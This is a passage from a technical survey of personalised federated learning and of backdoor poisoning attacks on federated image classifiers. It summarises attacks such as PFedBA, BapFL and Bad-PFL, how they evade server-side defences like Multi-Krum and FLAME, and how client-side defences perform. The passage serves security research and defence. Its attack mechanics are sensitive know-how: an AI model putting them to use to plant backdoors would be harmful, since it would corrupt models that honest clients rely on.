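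A second experiment began with a FedAvg model that scored 74.4 percent before adaptation and 88.4 percent after it. The researchers trained it for another 200 rounds in two ways. With one local step per round, accuracy rose to 83.2 percent before adaptation but fell to 87.6 percent after it. With ten local steps, the figures were 81.2 and 88.6 percent. The one-step method, which optimises only the common model, therefore made it a slightly worse starting point, by 0.8 percentage points.

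### Personalised models tied to a shared one

**pFedMe**, which Dinh, Tran and Nguyen (2020), in *Personalized Federated Learning with Moreau Envelopes*, proposed, doesn't fix the number of adaptation steps. Each client has its own parameters $\theta_i$ and pays a penalty for moving them away from the shared parameters $w$. The objective is

$$\min_w\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\min_{\theta_i}\Big\{f_i(\theta_i)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta_i-w\rVert^2\Big\}$$

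A large $\lambda$ keeps clients' models close to the shared model, which suits clients with little or unreliable data, while a small $\lambda$ lets each model fit its client's own data more closely.

In each local step, the client first finds a good $\theta_i$ for the current $w$, usually with a few gradient steps. It then moves $w$ towards $\theta_i$, because the gradient of its part of the objective with respect to $w$ is simply

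$$\lambda(w-\theta_i)$$

The client sends its version of $w$ to the server and keeps $\theta_i$ as its personalised model. This requires no Hessian, but if finding $\theta_i$ takes five gradient steps, the client does about five times as much computation as in FedAvg.

Dinh and colleagues show that the adaptation step in Per-FedAvg solves a similar problem with $\lambda=1/a$, but replaces the client's loss with a straight-line approximation, which is why a large step can overshoot. In the two-client example, pFedMe with $\lambda=10$ gives a shared parameter of 7.86 and personalised parameters of 7.14 and 8.57. With $\lambda=1$, the values are 6.25, 3.13 and 9.38. Neither client goes past its own optimum, however small $\lambda$ is.

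The proof for losses with several minima, such as those of neural networks, requires $\lambda$ to be at least about 2.8 times the largest curvature. With losses like those in the example, a client could then move at most about a quarter of the way from the shared model to its own optimum, so the guarantee covers only fairly mild personalisation.

In tests by Dinh and colleagues, 20 clients each held two of the ten MNIST digits. With a small neural network and settings tuned for each method, accuracy was 98.8 percent for FedAvg, 98.9 for Per-FedAvg and 99.5 for pFedMe. On artificial data split among 100 clients, the figures were 83.6, 85.0 and 86.4 percent. Per-FedAvg's personalised models had one adaptation step, while pFedMe's had several, and the paper doesn't describe any fine-tuning of the FedAvg model. The results don't show whether pFedMe would still be more accurate if FedAvg's clients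 could also fine-tune the model for several steps.

### When simple fine-tuning is enough

Later comparisons often include a fine-tuned version of FedAvg, which does well. In a test on MNIST in *Personalized Interpretation on Federated Learning* (2024), clients training alone averaged 95.8 percent accuracy, while fine-tuned FedAvg averaged 97.9 percent. Ditto, which trains a separate model for each client and keeps it near the shared one, much as pFedMe does, reached 95.9 percent. The paper's own method did best, at 98.6 percent, but its lead over fine-tuned FedAvg was smaller than FedAvg's standard deviation of about one point.

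Clustering's advantage over one global model can disappear once each client fine-tunes the model it receives. Kim (2026), in *Global Federated Learning strategies for building efficient personalized models*, tested this with reward models, which predict which answers a person will prefer. The clients had conflicting preferences, which seemed likely to favour separate starting models for like-minded groups. Kim compared one shared model with three, four or five clustered ones, and with clusters based on the true preference groups. With enough local fine-tuning, the single model gave the best personalised accuracy, even when the groups differed in size.

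Neither comparison tests Per-FedAvg against fine-tuned FedAvg, so neither contradicts the results of Fallah and colleagues, who allowed only one adaptation step. A specially trained starting point probably matters most when clients have too little data or computing power to take more than one step.

Longer adaptation can make a client's model overfit its local data. To reduce this risk, *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) proposes training only the final layer first, then the whole model. The starting point can also help. When Jiang and colleagues continued training their FedAvg model with ten local steps per round, its accuracy after adaptation stayed about the same over a wide range of local passes. This is useful on a phone, where there may be too little data to tell when to stop.

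## Backdoors planted in the shared starting point

In a meta-learning system, a malicious client helps set the starting point from which every other client adapts. Honest clients then train on their own clean data, which could remove what the attacker planted. How much it removes depends on whether the planted behaviour causes errors on that data.

### What adaptation can and can't undo

The quadratic loss from the previous section, $\tfrac12h(w-c)^2$, shows why. Each adaptation step of size $a$ multiplies the distance between $w$ and the client's optimum $c$ by $1-ah$. If an attacker shifts the starting point by $d$, then after $k$ steps the client's model still differs from the one it would otherwise have reached by

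$$(1-ah)^k\,d$$

The curvature $h$ measures how strongly the client's data penalise a wrong value of the parameter. With steps of size 0.1, the share of the shift that remains is:

| Curvature | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1% | almost none | almost none |
| 1 | 35% | 0.003% | almost none |
| 0.01 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Adaptation quickly corrects the parameters that matter for the client's own data and barely changes the rest. A backdoor can remain in those other parameters because clean data contain no triggers and so provide little signal about how the model should respond to one.

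Suppose a model predicts $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, where $x_2$ describes a small patch in the corner of an image. In clean images $x_2$ is either −0.1 or 0.1 at random. With half the squared error as the loss, the curvature for $w_2$ is the average of $x_2^2$, or 0.01. An attacker who raises $w_2$ by 1 changes predictions on clean images by only 0.1. If an image contains a trigger that makes $x_2$ equal to 5, the prediction changes by 5, and the change is still 4.95 after ten steps of adaptation.

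Longer training doesn't always remove the shift. pFedMe penalises clients for moving away from the shared model, so even a fully adapted client keeps a share $\lambda/(\lambda+h)$ of the shift, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty and $h$ is the curvature of the client's loss. With $\lambda=10$, the client keeps 67 percent where the curvature is 5 and 99.9 percent where it is 0.01.

This example illustrates the idea but doesn't prove it for deep networks. Their losses aren't quadratic, and the parameters that respond to a trigger usually also help to classify ordinary images, so adaptation may disrupt a backdoor by accident. Experiments are needed to measure how often that happens.

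### A single poisoned round

Chen and colleagues tested this with Reptile on two image datasets, MiniImagenet and Omniglot, which contains handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. *Defending Against Poisoning Backdoor Attacks on Federated Meta-Learning* (Chen, Babakniya and colleagues, 2022) added CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. In each test, a client adapted the shared model to a task with five classes, using five examples of each.

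The attacker wanted the model to mislabel images of one class as another when they carried a visual trigger. On MiniImagenet, the model was supposed to classify marked pictures of a yawl (a sailing boat) as arctic foxes, and on CelebA, to identify a man in a black cowboy hat as somebody else. The attack can affect a client only if the target class is one of the five in that client's task.

One of the four clients was malicious, and three clients took part in each round. The honest clients first trained the model to high accuracy. The malicious client then took part in only one round, multiplying its update by three to offset the averaging. The table shows the attack success rate, in percent, on marked images that the attacker had not used in training. The later figures follow another 50 rounds of honest training on Omniglot and 100 on the other two datasets.

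| Dataset | After the attack | After more honest rounds | After the attack, with correct examples | After more honest rounds, with correct examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot | 77 | 50 | 75 | 40 |
| MiniImagenet | 55 | 48 | 32 | 25 |
| CelebA | 90 | 67 | 76 | 60 |

In the first two columns of results, the attacked class, such as the yawl, is not one of the client's five classes. Every answer is therefore wrong, and a random guess would match the attacker's choice 20 percent of the time. These errors still matter in face recognition, where the system could mistake a stranger for a particular friend. In the last two columns, the client's task includes the attacked class, and its adaptation data contain correctly labelled examples. These columns are better evidence that the backdoor overrides what a client has learned, because the model could have answered correctly.

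The correct examples helped only partly. A likely reason is that honest clients' pictures of yawls, the attacked class, carried no trigger, so they taught the model what a yawl looks like but not to ignore the trigger.

Longer adaptation made little difference either. When clients took 500 adaptation steps instead of 50 right after the attack, with no correct examples, the backdoor still worked on more than 80 percent of new images on Omniglot, about 50 percent on MiniImagenet and 92 percent on CelebA. Giving clients 15 examples per class instead of five lowered the CelebA rate to 85 percent. With eight clients instead of four, the backdoor still worked on 70 percent of new CelebA images after 100 honest rounds.

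Accuracy on other classes didn't reliably reveal the backdoor. It stayed above 98 percent on Omniglot and around 85 percent on CelebA, but fell from 60 to 50 percent on MiniImagenet, which an operator would probably notice.

These conditions favour the attacker. It was one of only three participants in its round, it had trained for far longer than an honest client does, and the server accepted updates of any norm. Norm clipping would have limited the effect of multiplying the update by three. The experiments show that a backdoor in the starting point can survive clean training, but they are weaker evidence of how easily an attacker could put it there.

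### Classifying by similarity to local examples

Chen and colleagues also proposed a defence that each client can apply by itself. The server doesn't have to inspect any updates, so it can use secure aggregation. The client proceeds as follows:

1. It removes the shared model's final layer, which chooses the class, and keeps the layers that turn an image into a list of features.
2. It mixes the remaining parameters with random ones, $\theta'=\delta\theta+(1-\delta)\theta_{\text{random}}$. In the main tests $\delta$ was 0.3, so the shared model contributed 30 percent.
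3. It classifies a new image by comparing the image's features with those of its own labelled examples.
4. It trains the comparison on its own data, first alone and then together with the feature layers.

For the comparison, let $c_k$ be the cosine similarity between the new image's features and those of example $k$. The example's weight is

$$a_k=\frac{e^{\beta c_k}}{\sum_j e^{\beta c_j}}$$

and the client adds up the weights for each class. Suppose it has one picture of a yawl and one of a fox, and a new image has a similarity of 0.8 to the yawl and 0.2 to the fox. With $\beta=5$, the yawl gets 95 percent of the weight. The client trains $\beta$ itself, along with weights for the individual features, which can reduce the influence of features that respond to the trigger.

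The attacker can't alter the client's examples or the way it compares them, but it can influence the features, for instance by making those of a marked yawl resemble those of a fox. This is why the client also mixes in random parameters. Mixing with $\delta=0.3$ immediately shrinks any planted shift to 30 percent, whatever the curvature, even in parameters that ordinary adaptation barely changes. It also discards much of what the model learned from honest clients, which the client then has to relearn from a few examples.

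The results, in percent, for clients without correct examples of the attacked class were roughly:

| Dataset | Attack success, ordinary adaptation | Attack success, defence | Accuracy on new classes, ordinary adaptation | Accuracy on new classes, defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot | over 80 | 20 | over 99 | over 96 |
| MiniImagenet | 50 to 75 | 20 | 50 | 35 |
| CelebA | 92 to 100 | 50 | 74 | 70 |

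On Omniglot, the defence reduced the attack's success rate to chance and lowered accuracy by about three points. It was equally effective on MiniImagenet but lowered accuracy by 15 points, on top of the ten already lost to the attack. On CelebA, the dataset closest to a real security application, the backdoor still worked about half the time.

Further tests in the 2020 paper suggest that most of the improvement came from the random parameters, although the paper credits removing the decision layer from the shared model. When clients mixed in random parameters but kept an ordinary decision layer, the results on Omniglot were nearly the same, and attack success on MiniImagenet fell to 30 percent instead of 20. When they used the comparison but less randomness ($\delta=0.6$), the backdoor survived on Omniglot and still worked about 90 percent of the time on CelebA. The comparison did make the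 outcome more predictable. With random parameters and an ordinary decision layer, a client's accuracy was sometimes no better than guessing early in adaptation, and high attack success followed.

A client therefore has to choose $\delta$ well, and Chen and colleagues leave open how to do this. A client that has never seen the trigger can measure how much the defence lowers its accuracy, but not whether the defence has worked.

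### When clean training reinforces a backdoor

Adaptation might do worse than leave a backdoor alone. Let $g_{\text{main}}$ be the gradient of the client's ordinary loss and $g_{\text{trigger}}$ the gradient of the loss for giving triggered inputs the attacker's label. A small adaptation step of size $a$ follows the first gradient and changes the second loss by approximately

$$-a\;g_{\text{main}}\cdot g_{\text{trigger}}$$

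Suppose a client training on clean data takes a step of size 0.1 with $g_{\text{main}}=(3,0)$. If $g_{\text{trigger}}$ is (−2, 1), the backdoor's loss rises by 0.6 and the backdoor starts to weaken. If it is (0, 2), the loss doesn't change, much as in the example with low curvature. If it is (2, 1), the loss falls by 0.6, so the training strengthens the backdoor.

Lyu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Lurking in the shadows*, built an attack called **PFedBA** on this idea. The attacker searches for a trigger whose training signal agrees with that of the main task, rather than fixing one in advance. The search also favours triggers that already tend to make the current model output the attacker's chosen label, so planting the backdoor requires only small changes to the model. The attacker needs no information about honest clients or the defences in use.

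The tests covered ten personalised methods, including fine-tuned FedAvg, both approximate versions of Per-FedAvg, pFedMe, Ditto and two methods in which clients keep part of the model private. Ten of the 100 clients were malicious, and the server drew ten clients per round. The researchers used Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), the two CIFAR datasets and N-BaIoT (network traffic from household devices).

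The first figure in each table cell is the attack success rate of an ordinary attack, in which malicious clients train on a fixed trigger. The second is PFedBA's. Both are percentages, averaged over honest clients' adapted models, with no defence in place.

| Data | FedAvg, fine-tuned | Per-FedAvg, first-order | Per-FedAvg, Hessian-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 49.6 / 97.4 | 33.2 / 99.3 | 14.9 / 93.0 |
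| CIFAR-10 | 43.7 / 98.7 | 89.5 / 99.9 | 51.1 / 83.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 82.0 / 100 | 93.0 / 100 | 92.7 / 99.8 |
| N-BaIoT | 92.7 / 100 | 75.7 / 93.7 | 53.3 / 82.7 |

PFedBA succeeded more than 80 percent of the time in every case and kept clean accuracy within about two points of its level without an attack. Lyu and colleagues say that earlier attacks often struggle against personalised methods. This held on Fashion-MNIST, where clients had very uneven data, but on CIFAR-100 even the ordinary attack succeeded more than 90 percent of the time with both versions of Per-FedAvg.

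On Fashion-MNIST and N-BaIoT, meta-learning seems to offer some protection against the ordinary attack, but this may be because the researchers gave Per-FedAvg a learning rate ten times lower than fine-tuned FedAvg's. On the CIFAR datasets, where the rates were equal, the ordinary attack succeeded more often with both versions of Per-FedAvg than with fine-tuned FedAvg.

The Hessian-free version's lower rates under PFedBA don't make it a good defence either. It was also the least accurate of the three methods without an attack, reaching 78.2 percent on CIFAR-10, compared with 86.7 for the first-order version and 90.3 for fine-tuned FedAvg. It may have learned the backdoor less well simply because it learns less well in general.

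Both parts of the trigger search contributed to the attack's success. When the server used Multi-Krum or DnC (which discards updates far out along the direction of greatest variation) with Hessian-free Per-FedAvg on Fashion-MNIST, PFedBA's success rate was about 90 percent. It fell below 11 percent when the attacker did not search for patterns that the model already tended to misclassify. Some of the attack's success may therefore come from a weakness that the model would have even without poisoning. Applying the finished trigger to a model trained without malicious clients would show how much.

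### Defences against PFedBA

The server-side defences worked much better against a fixed trigger than against PFedBA. With first-order Per-FedAvg, the attack success rate in percent was:

| Defence on the server | Fashion-MNIST, ordinary attack | Fashion-MNIST, PFedBA | CIFAR-10, ordinary attack | CIFAR-10, PFedBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2 | 99.3 | 89.5 | 99.9 |
| Multi-Krum | 10.5 | 99.1 | 71.2 | 100 |
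| Trimmed mean | 15.6 | 98.6 | 81.4 | 99.9 |
| DnC | 17.7 | 99.0 | 86.9 | 100 |
| FLAME | 10.4 | 99.4 | 36.5 | 99.7 |

On Fashion-MNIST, Multi-Krum and FLAME stopped the ordinary attack completely, reducing its success rate to the roughly 10 percent of triggered images that receive the attacker's label even without an attack. None of the four rules had any real effect on PFedBA. They work by detecting unusual updates, and PFedBA's updates differ little from those of honest clients because the attack requires only small changes to the model. FLAME also lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 86.7 to 82.0 percent when there was no attack.

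FLTrust did no better, with attack success rates of 99.2 percent on Fashion-MNIST and 99.8 percent on CIFAR-10. A clean dataset on the server doesn't help if the malicious updates point in nearly the same direction as the server's own update.

Clients can also try to clean the model they receive. Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a likely trigger and then trains the model to ignore it, reduced PFedBA's success rate on Fashion-MNIST to 79.1 percent with first-order Per-FedAvg and 70.6 percent with the Hessian-free version. Neural Attention Distillation reduced it to 88.1 and 76.7 percent. Both helped more than most of the server's rules, but the remaining success rates are still a serious threat.

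The researchers also tested PFedBA against FLCert, in which many separately trained models vote on each prediction. They trained 500 models, each on four of 20 clients. Four of the 20 were malicious, and PFedBA still succeeded more than 90 percent of the time. FLCert had little chance in this test, because a random group of four contains at least one malicious client about 62 percent of the time, so most of the voting models were probably compromised. Smaller groups would include attackers less often, but each model would learn from less data. FLCert also takes a lot of computation, because every client has to adapt all 500 models.

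All clients adapt the same starting point, so the damage isn't confined to one group, as it can be with clustering. Lyu and colleagues report that PFedBA succeeded more than 80 percent of the time for every honest client, whatever the defence. Several of their averages are below 80 percent, so that claim can't be quite right, but the high averages do mean the attack reached most clients.

The results apply most directly to systems with a substantial share of malicious clients. The lowest share tested was 5 percent, and PFedBA still succeeded more than 70 percent of the time at that level, but even 5 percent is implausibly high for a large network of phones. The image triggers were also fairly conspicuous. On CIFAR-10, the trigger was an eight-by-eight-pixel square in the centre of the picture, where it would cover part of the object.

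### Adapting without labels

In all these experiments, clients adapted their models to labelled data before using them. In test-time adaptation, a client instead keeps adjusting its model to the unlabelled inputs it receives while making predictions. This can help when conditions change, such as when a camera lens gets dirty. Tent, a common method, adjusts a small set of parameters to make the model's predictions more confident. Another method, CoTTA, changes more of the model.

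In a federated version, clients send their adjusted parameters to the server, which combines them and returns the result. *FedPoisonTTP* (Iftee, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) studies malicious clients that alter their own inputs so that their models adapt harmfully. The attack is meant to lower honest clients' accuracy in general, not to plant a backdoor, but it works through the same shared parameters. Honest clients have no labels with which to correct those parameters, and making their predictions more confident doesn't help if the predictions are wrong.

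The researchers used CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, versions of the CIFAR test images with blur, noise and other distortions at the highest severity. Five of the ten clients were malicious and altered half of their inputs. Accuracy in percent, for honest clients in the last column, was:

| Data and method | No adaptation | Adapting alone, no attack | Sharing through FedAvg, no attack | Sharing through FedAvg, attacked |
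|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, Tent | 56.5 | 81.1 | 81.2 | 78.0 |
| CIFAR-10-C, CoTTA | 56.5 | 81.8 | 81.6 | 74.8 |
| CIFAR-100-C, Tent | 54.3 | 68.6 | 68.1 | 55.2 |
| CIFAR-100-C, CoTTA | 54.3 | 66.2 | 65.9 | 50.7 |

On CIFAR-100-C, the attack removed nearly all the benefit of adapting with Tent and made CoTTA worse than not adapting. Small batches increased the damage because each altered input had more influence on the client's update. Two personalised ways of combining updates, pFedGraph and FedAMP, gave almost the same results as FedAvg. The tests did not include a robust aggregation rule.

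The attack may not have caused the smaller losses, such as the three-point loss with Tent on CIFAR-10-C. Honest clients that used CoTTA alone also scored three to five points lower in the attack experiments, even though they received nothing from the malicious clients, so something else must have lowered their scores. The losses of 13 and 15 points on CIFAR-100-C are too large to dismiss in this way. However, they depend on half of the clients being malicious, whereas Iftee and colleagues describe their attacker as a single client.

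The same figures suggest that honest clients could protect themselves by not sharing their test-time adjustments. In these experiments, malicious clients would then have had no way to reach them, and the honest clients would have lost almost no accuracy. Without an attack, sharing improved accuracy by at most 0.1 points over adapting alone, and on CIFAR-100-C it made accuracy slightly worse.

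## Whether personalisation itself stops backdoors

Local adaptation often leaves a backdoor in place, because clean data barely change the parameters that respond to a trigger. Some personalised methods keep part of each client's model private throughout training, so no other client can alter it. Qin, Yao and colleagues (2023) found in *Revisiting Personalized Federated Learning* that this gave strong protection. Later papers report attacks that succeed anyway, but most assume a more powerful attacker.

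### One attacker that can change only its data

Under full sharing, clients exchange all of a model's parameters, while under partial sharing each client keeps some private. In **FedRep**, clients share the layers that turn an image into a list of features, and each keeps a private classifier, the final layer that turns those features into class scores. In **FedBN**, clients share everything except the batch normalisation layers, which rescale values as they pass through the network.

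Qin and colleagues compared these two methods with four that use full sharing: Ditto, pFedMe, FedEM and fine-tuned FedAvg. They ran 600 experiments on FEMNIST and CIFAR-10. Each experiment had 100 or 200 clients, including one malicious client that took part in every tenth round. Since 10 or 20 clients took part per round, the attacker supplied at most 1 percent of all contributions. The attacker could alter its data but not its training software.

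They tested four kinds of trigger:

- BadNet, a small grid pattern in the corner of the image
- Blended, a faint cartoon picture laid over the whole image
- SIG, a faint wave pattern
- edge-case images, which are unusual examples such as planes in one airline's colours, with no added mark

FedRep did best, keeping the backdoor's success rate below 10 percent for three of the triggers and below 20 percent for Blended. FedBN kept the rate below 20 percent for all four triggers on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a fairly large network. With plain FedAvg on the same network, BadNet succeeded 89.2 percent of the time and Blended 97.5 percent.

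Methods that share the full model gave no comparable protection. Fine-tuning for 50 passes over the local data did not change the success rate of the Blended attack. pFedMe seemed to resist the attacks at first, but their success rate rose by about 15 percent when clients made six local passes per round instead of three. Loosening the tie between Ditto's personalised and shared models lowered attack success slightly but slowed training considerably.

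### Why a private classifier helps

Suppose the shared layers produce three features: how cat-like an image is, how dog-like it is, and a spare feature that is zero for ordinary images. An ordinary cat image gives (1, 0, 0). A malicious client trains the shared layers so that a cat image with a trigger gives (1, 0, 5), and trains its own classifier to add the spare feature to the score for "dog". Its model then scores the image with the trigger 1 for "cat" and 5 for "dog".

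An honest client receives the same shared layers, but its classifier has not learned to use the spare feature, so the weight on that feature is still close to its random starting value, say 0.02. The client scores the marked cat 1 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog", so it classifies the image correctly.

Qin and colleagues found evidence for this explanation by plotting the features that FedRep's shared layers produced. Most images with a trigger formed their own cluster, so the shared layers had learned to recognise the trigger even though the honest clients' classifiers did not respond to it.

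In *Bad-PFL*, Fan, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea more directly. They took FedRep models from a poisoned system, froze the shared layers and briefly trained the private classifiers on a mixture of clean and triggered images. This raised one attack's success rate from 28.4 to 98.7 percent. With unpoisoned shared layers, the same training raised it only to 10.5 percent, so the poisoned layers already contained the backdoor.

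Qin and colleagues suggest that FedBN protects against backdoors because clients with different data develop different normalisation layers, which stop the trigger from activating the same parts of each network. If so, the protection should weaken when clients' data are alike. It did, and with IID data FedBN gave ResNet-18 no protection.

They also conclude that protection increases with the degree of personalisation, but their evidence is thin. Only two of the six methods used partial sharing, and one of their own tests is evidence against the conclusion. The model resisted Blended better when clients kept only each normalisation layer's learned scale and shift private than under FedBN, which also keeps the layer's running averages private. Which parameters stay private seems to matter more than how many do.

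### Resetting the classifier

Qin and colleagues based a defence on this explanation, called **Simple-Tuning**, which works with models trained under full sharing. After federated training ends, each client resets its classifier to random weights and retrains it on local data, leaving the other layers unchanged.

Replacing the classifier with a random one is essential. In the example, a client under full sharing receives a classifier that already adds the spare feature to the score for "dog". Training on clean images wouldn't change that weight, but the random replacement removes it.

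For FedAvg models on CIFAR-10, the results in percent were:

| Network | Trigger | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, classifier fine-tuned | Attack success, Simple-Tuning | Accuracy, before and after Simple-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | BadNet | 89.2 | 90.1 | 39.3 | 78.1, 80.9 |
| ResNet-18 | Blended | 97.5 | 97.4 | 47.2 | 78.1, 81.1 |
| Small network | BadNet | 76.5 | 71.0 | 6.4 | 74.4, 76.0 |
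| Small network | Blended | 76.7 | 77.1 | 13.8 | 74.5, 76.1 |

Results for Ditto were similar, although accuracy on the small network fell by about one point. Simple-Tuning takes little compute because each client trains a single layer for ten passes. But the Blended attack still worked almost half the time on ResNet-18, so Simple-Tuning reduces the danger on larger networks without removing it. The shared layers may have already made triggered images look somewhat like the target class, which a new classifier can't correct.

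### BapFL attacks the shared features

*BapFL* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack that exploits this weakness. A malicious client trains the shared layers to give triggered images the features of the target class, rather than creating a new feature for the trigger. In the example, the shared layers would give a marked cat the features (0, 1, 0), so any classifier that recognises dogs would call it a dog. The malicious client trains its own classifier only on clean images, which keeps it similar to honest clients' classifiers, and varies it at random during training so that the attack works on many different classifiers.

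This requires control over the training procedure, which the attacker in the experiments by Qin and colleagues didn't have. Assuming such control is reasonable for a hospital that runs its own software or a phone whose owner has modified the app, but less so for an attacker who can only feed bad examples to software they can't change.

Ye and colleagues mainly attacked FedPer, which divides the model as FedRep does but trains both parts together. They used 50 clients with moderately uneven data (a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5). Two were malicious, and once the model had reached its normal accuracy, both were among the five clients in every round. BapFL succeeded 94.2 percent of the time on MNIST, 80.9 percent on Fashion-MNIST and 58.9 percent on CIFAR-10, without lowering accuracy on clean images.

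On MNIST, they also tested several defences against BapFL and against an attack that only changes data. Attack success in percent was:

| Defence | Data-only attack | BapFL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4 | 94.2 |
| Norm clipping, strictest setting | 6.6 | 46.1 |
| Median | 6.7 | 46.8 |
| Trimmed mean, dropping 40% from each end | 6.9 | 52.9 |
| Multi-Krum | 0.5 | 9.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 11.8 | 94.6 |
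| Simple-Tuning | 5.1 | 88.7 |

The first row isolates the effect of controlling the training, because the number of attackers, the data and the model were the same. Simple-Tuning barely helped against BapFL because a new classifier also learns to associate dog-like features with dogs.

Multi-Krum did best, but Ye and colleagues gave it the exact number of malicious clients. When the attackers also limited how far their updates strayed, BapFL's success rate against it rose to 70.6 percent. (With five participants, the trimmed mean in the table leaves only the middle value, so it should match the median. The six-point difference gives a sense of how uncertain the figures are.)

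BapFL didn't depend on having two malicious clients out of five, which is an extreme share. With one malicious client in every round, the attack still succeeded 89.7 percent of the time on MNIST and 53.5 percent on CIFAR-10. It remained effective when the attackers took part only every eighth round, but became much weaker when they took part every sixteenth round, unless they also enlarged their updates.

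The BapFL attack succeeded less often when clients' data differed more. With very uneven data (a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1), it succeeded 46.8 percent of the time on MNIST and 18.3 percent on CIFAR-10. With fairly similar data (a parameter of 3), it succeeded nearly 100 percent of the time on MNIST and 68.3 percent on CIFAR-10.

The number of private layers also affected how well the attacks worked. In an 11-layer network on CIFAR-10, sharing six layers instead of seven cut the success of the older attacks by more than 40 percent and reduced accuracy by about one point. Sharing even fewer layers gave more protection but lowered accuracy substantially.

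### Bad-PFL uses features that clean data teach

Fan and colleagues chose triggers that honest clients' own training would keep effective. In Bad-PFL, a generator slightly alters each image to add features that the shared model associates with the target class. An honest client can't train its model to ignore these features without making it worse at recognising that class. A second alteration weakens the features of the correct class. The altered image looks the same as the original to a person.

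The tests used 100 clients, ten of them malicious, with ten clients chosen at random per round. Fan and colleagues compared Bad-PFL with six earlier attacks on seven training methods. For five of these methods on CIFAR-10, the success rates in percent were:

| Method | What clients share | Most successful earlier attack | Bad-PFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | everything | 97.3 | 99.9 |
| Ditto | everything | 79.2 | 94.1 |
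| FedBN | all but normalisation layers | 59.5 | 82.2 |
| FedRep | all but the classifier | 28.4 | 98.0 |
| FedPAC | feature layers, and classifiers in weighted combinations | 82.1 | 99.1 |

The column for earlier attacks supports Qin and colleagues, even though there were more attackers and some controlled their training. FedRep resisted these attacks best. The most successful of them worked far more often on FedPAC, which combines classifiers from several clients, than on FedRep. This is consistent with the explanation based on private classifiers.

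Bad-PFL reversed the order of the two partial-sharing methods, with FedRep more exposed than FedBN. Fan and colleagues suggest this is because all FedRep clients use the same feature layers, while FedBN clients learn somewhat different features. Against FedRep, the attack succeeded at least 90 percent of the time for all but two clients.

Most defences did little to stop Bad-PFL. With FedRep, the attack still succeeded 96.2 percent of the time against Multi-Krum and 77.2 percent against the median, which also lowered accuracy from about 80 to 70 percent. A rule that uses only the sign of each combined update reduced success to 20.3 percent, but accuracy fell to 34.5 percent. Among defences that clients can apply themselves, 45 steps of fine-tuning left the success rate at 97.0 percent. I-BAU, which searches for triggers and trains the model to ignore them, left it at 76.6 percent, and Simple-Tuning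 left it at 88.8 percent.

As with PFedBA, it is unclear how much of this success comes from poisoning. Bad-PFL's triggered images closely resemble adversarial examples, which are slightly altered images that can fool even a model trained only on clean data. Fan and colleagues do not report how often their triggers work on a system trained without malicious clients.

With one malicious client among 100, Bad-PFL still succeeded 94.0 percent of the time. That figure is probably for FedRep, since the rate with FedBN was lower even with ten attackers. The result suggests that much of the effect may not need poisoning. If so, excluding malicious clients wouldn't solve the problem, because any participant that receives the shared model could create the triggers. The attack is harder to use than a fixed trigger, which could be a printed sticker, because the attacker has to compute a separate change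 for every image and insert it digitally.

### Comparing attackers with similar powers

The results look less contradictory when sorted by what the attackers can do. The table covers methods with private classifiers. The second column gives the malicious clients' average share of contributions during the attack, and the last gives attack success in percent.

| Study and attack | Malicious share | What the attacker used | Method and data | Attack success |
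|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues, three triggers | at most 1% | altered data | FedRep, CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST | below 10 |
| Qin and colleagues, Blended | at most 1% | altered data | FedRep, CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST | below 20 |
| Ye and colleagues, data-only | 40% | altered data | FedPer, MNIST | 14.4 |
| Lyu and colleagues, fixed trigger | 10% | altered data | FedRep, CIFAR-10 | 59.8 |
| Fan and colleagues, best earlier attack | 10% | altered data and training | FedRep, CIFAR-10 | 28.4 |
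| Ye and colleagues, BapFL | 40% | altered data and training | FedPer, MNIST | 94.2 |
| Fan and colleagues, Bad-PFL | 10% | altered training, and a new trigger for each image | FedRep, CIFAR-10 | 98.0 |

A private classifier protects against attackers that change only their data, but not reliably. On MNIST it held up even when malicious clients supplied 40 percent of the contributions. But in experiments by Lyu and colleagues, who proposed PFedBA, ordinary training on a fixed trigger succeeded 59.8 percent of the time with FedRep on CIFAR-10 and 84.9 percent on CIFAR-100. Their trigger covered a sixteenth of the image, far more than a small corner pattern, which may explain part of the difference.

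Protection also weakened in larger networks. Neurotoxin, an earlier attack that plants the backdoor in parameters that honest training rarely changes, succeeded against FedRep 28.4 percent of the time on ResNet-10 and 46.5 percent on ResNet-34. When clients had IID data, Neurotoxin succeeded against FedRep 75.3 percent of the time with only one malicious client. The private classifiers had protected honest clients partly because those clients' data differed from the attacker's.

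The case for FedBN is much weaker. Ye and colleagues found that it gave negligible protection even against a data-only attack. *DCInject* (Birhan, Wesego and colleagues, 2026) tested it with ten malicious clients out of 100, and the simple BadNet trigger succeeded 94.9 percent of the time on CIFAR-10. The paper's own trigger, which is spread across the whole image, succeeded only slightly more often, at 96.8 percent, but it survived cleaning better. After I-BAU, it still succeeded 90.3 percent of the time on one network, compared with 58.6 percent for BadNet.

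Lyu and colleagues also report results for FedBN, but on the two CIFAR datasets most of these match their results for fine-tuned FedAvg to the decimal, so they may not be an independent test.

BapFL shows that control over training can defeat a private classifier, but how widely the attack works is less clear. When Fan and colleagues tested it with FedRep on CIFAR-10, it succeeded only 22.8 percent of the time after Simple-Tuning, compared with 88.7 percent in the original MNIST test with FedPer. The BapFL paper also did not test one attacker on the exact tenth-round schedule that Qin and colleagues used, but its separate tests of a single attacker and of longer intervals suggest that the attack would still work on MNIST.

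The later papers also respond to a stronger claim than the original study made. Fan and colleagues describe a belief that personalised methods are immune to backdoors. In the original study, Qin and colleagues recommended partial sharing as possibly the better choice in practice and said that Simple-Tuning couldn't eliminate the risk. They also called for stronger attacks to test both.

### Distillation, clustering and meta-learning

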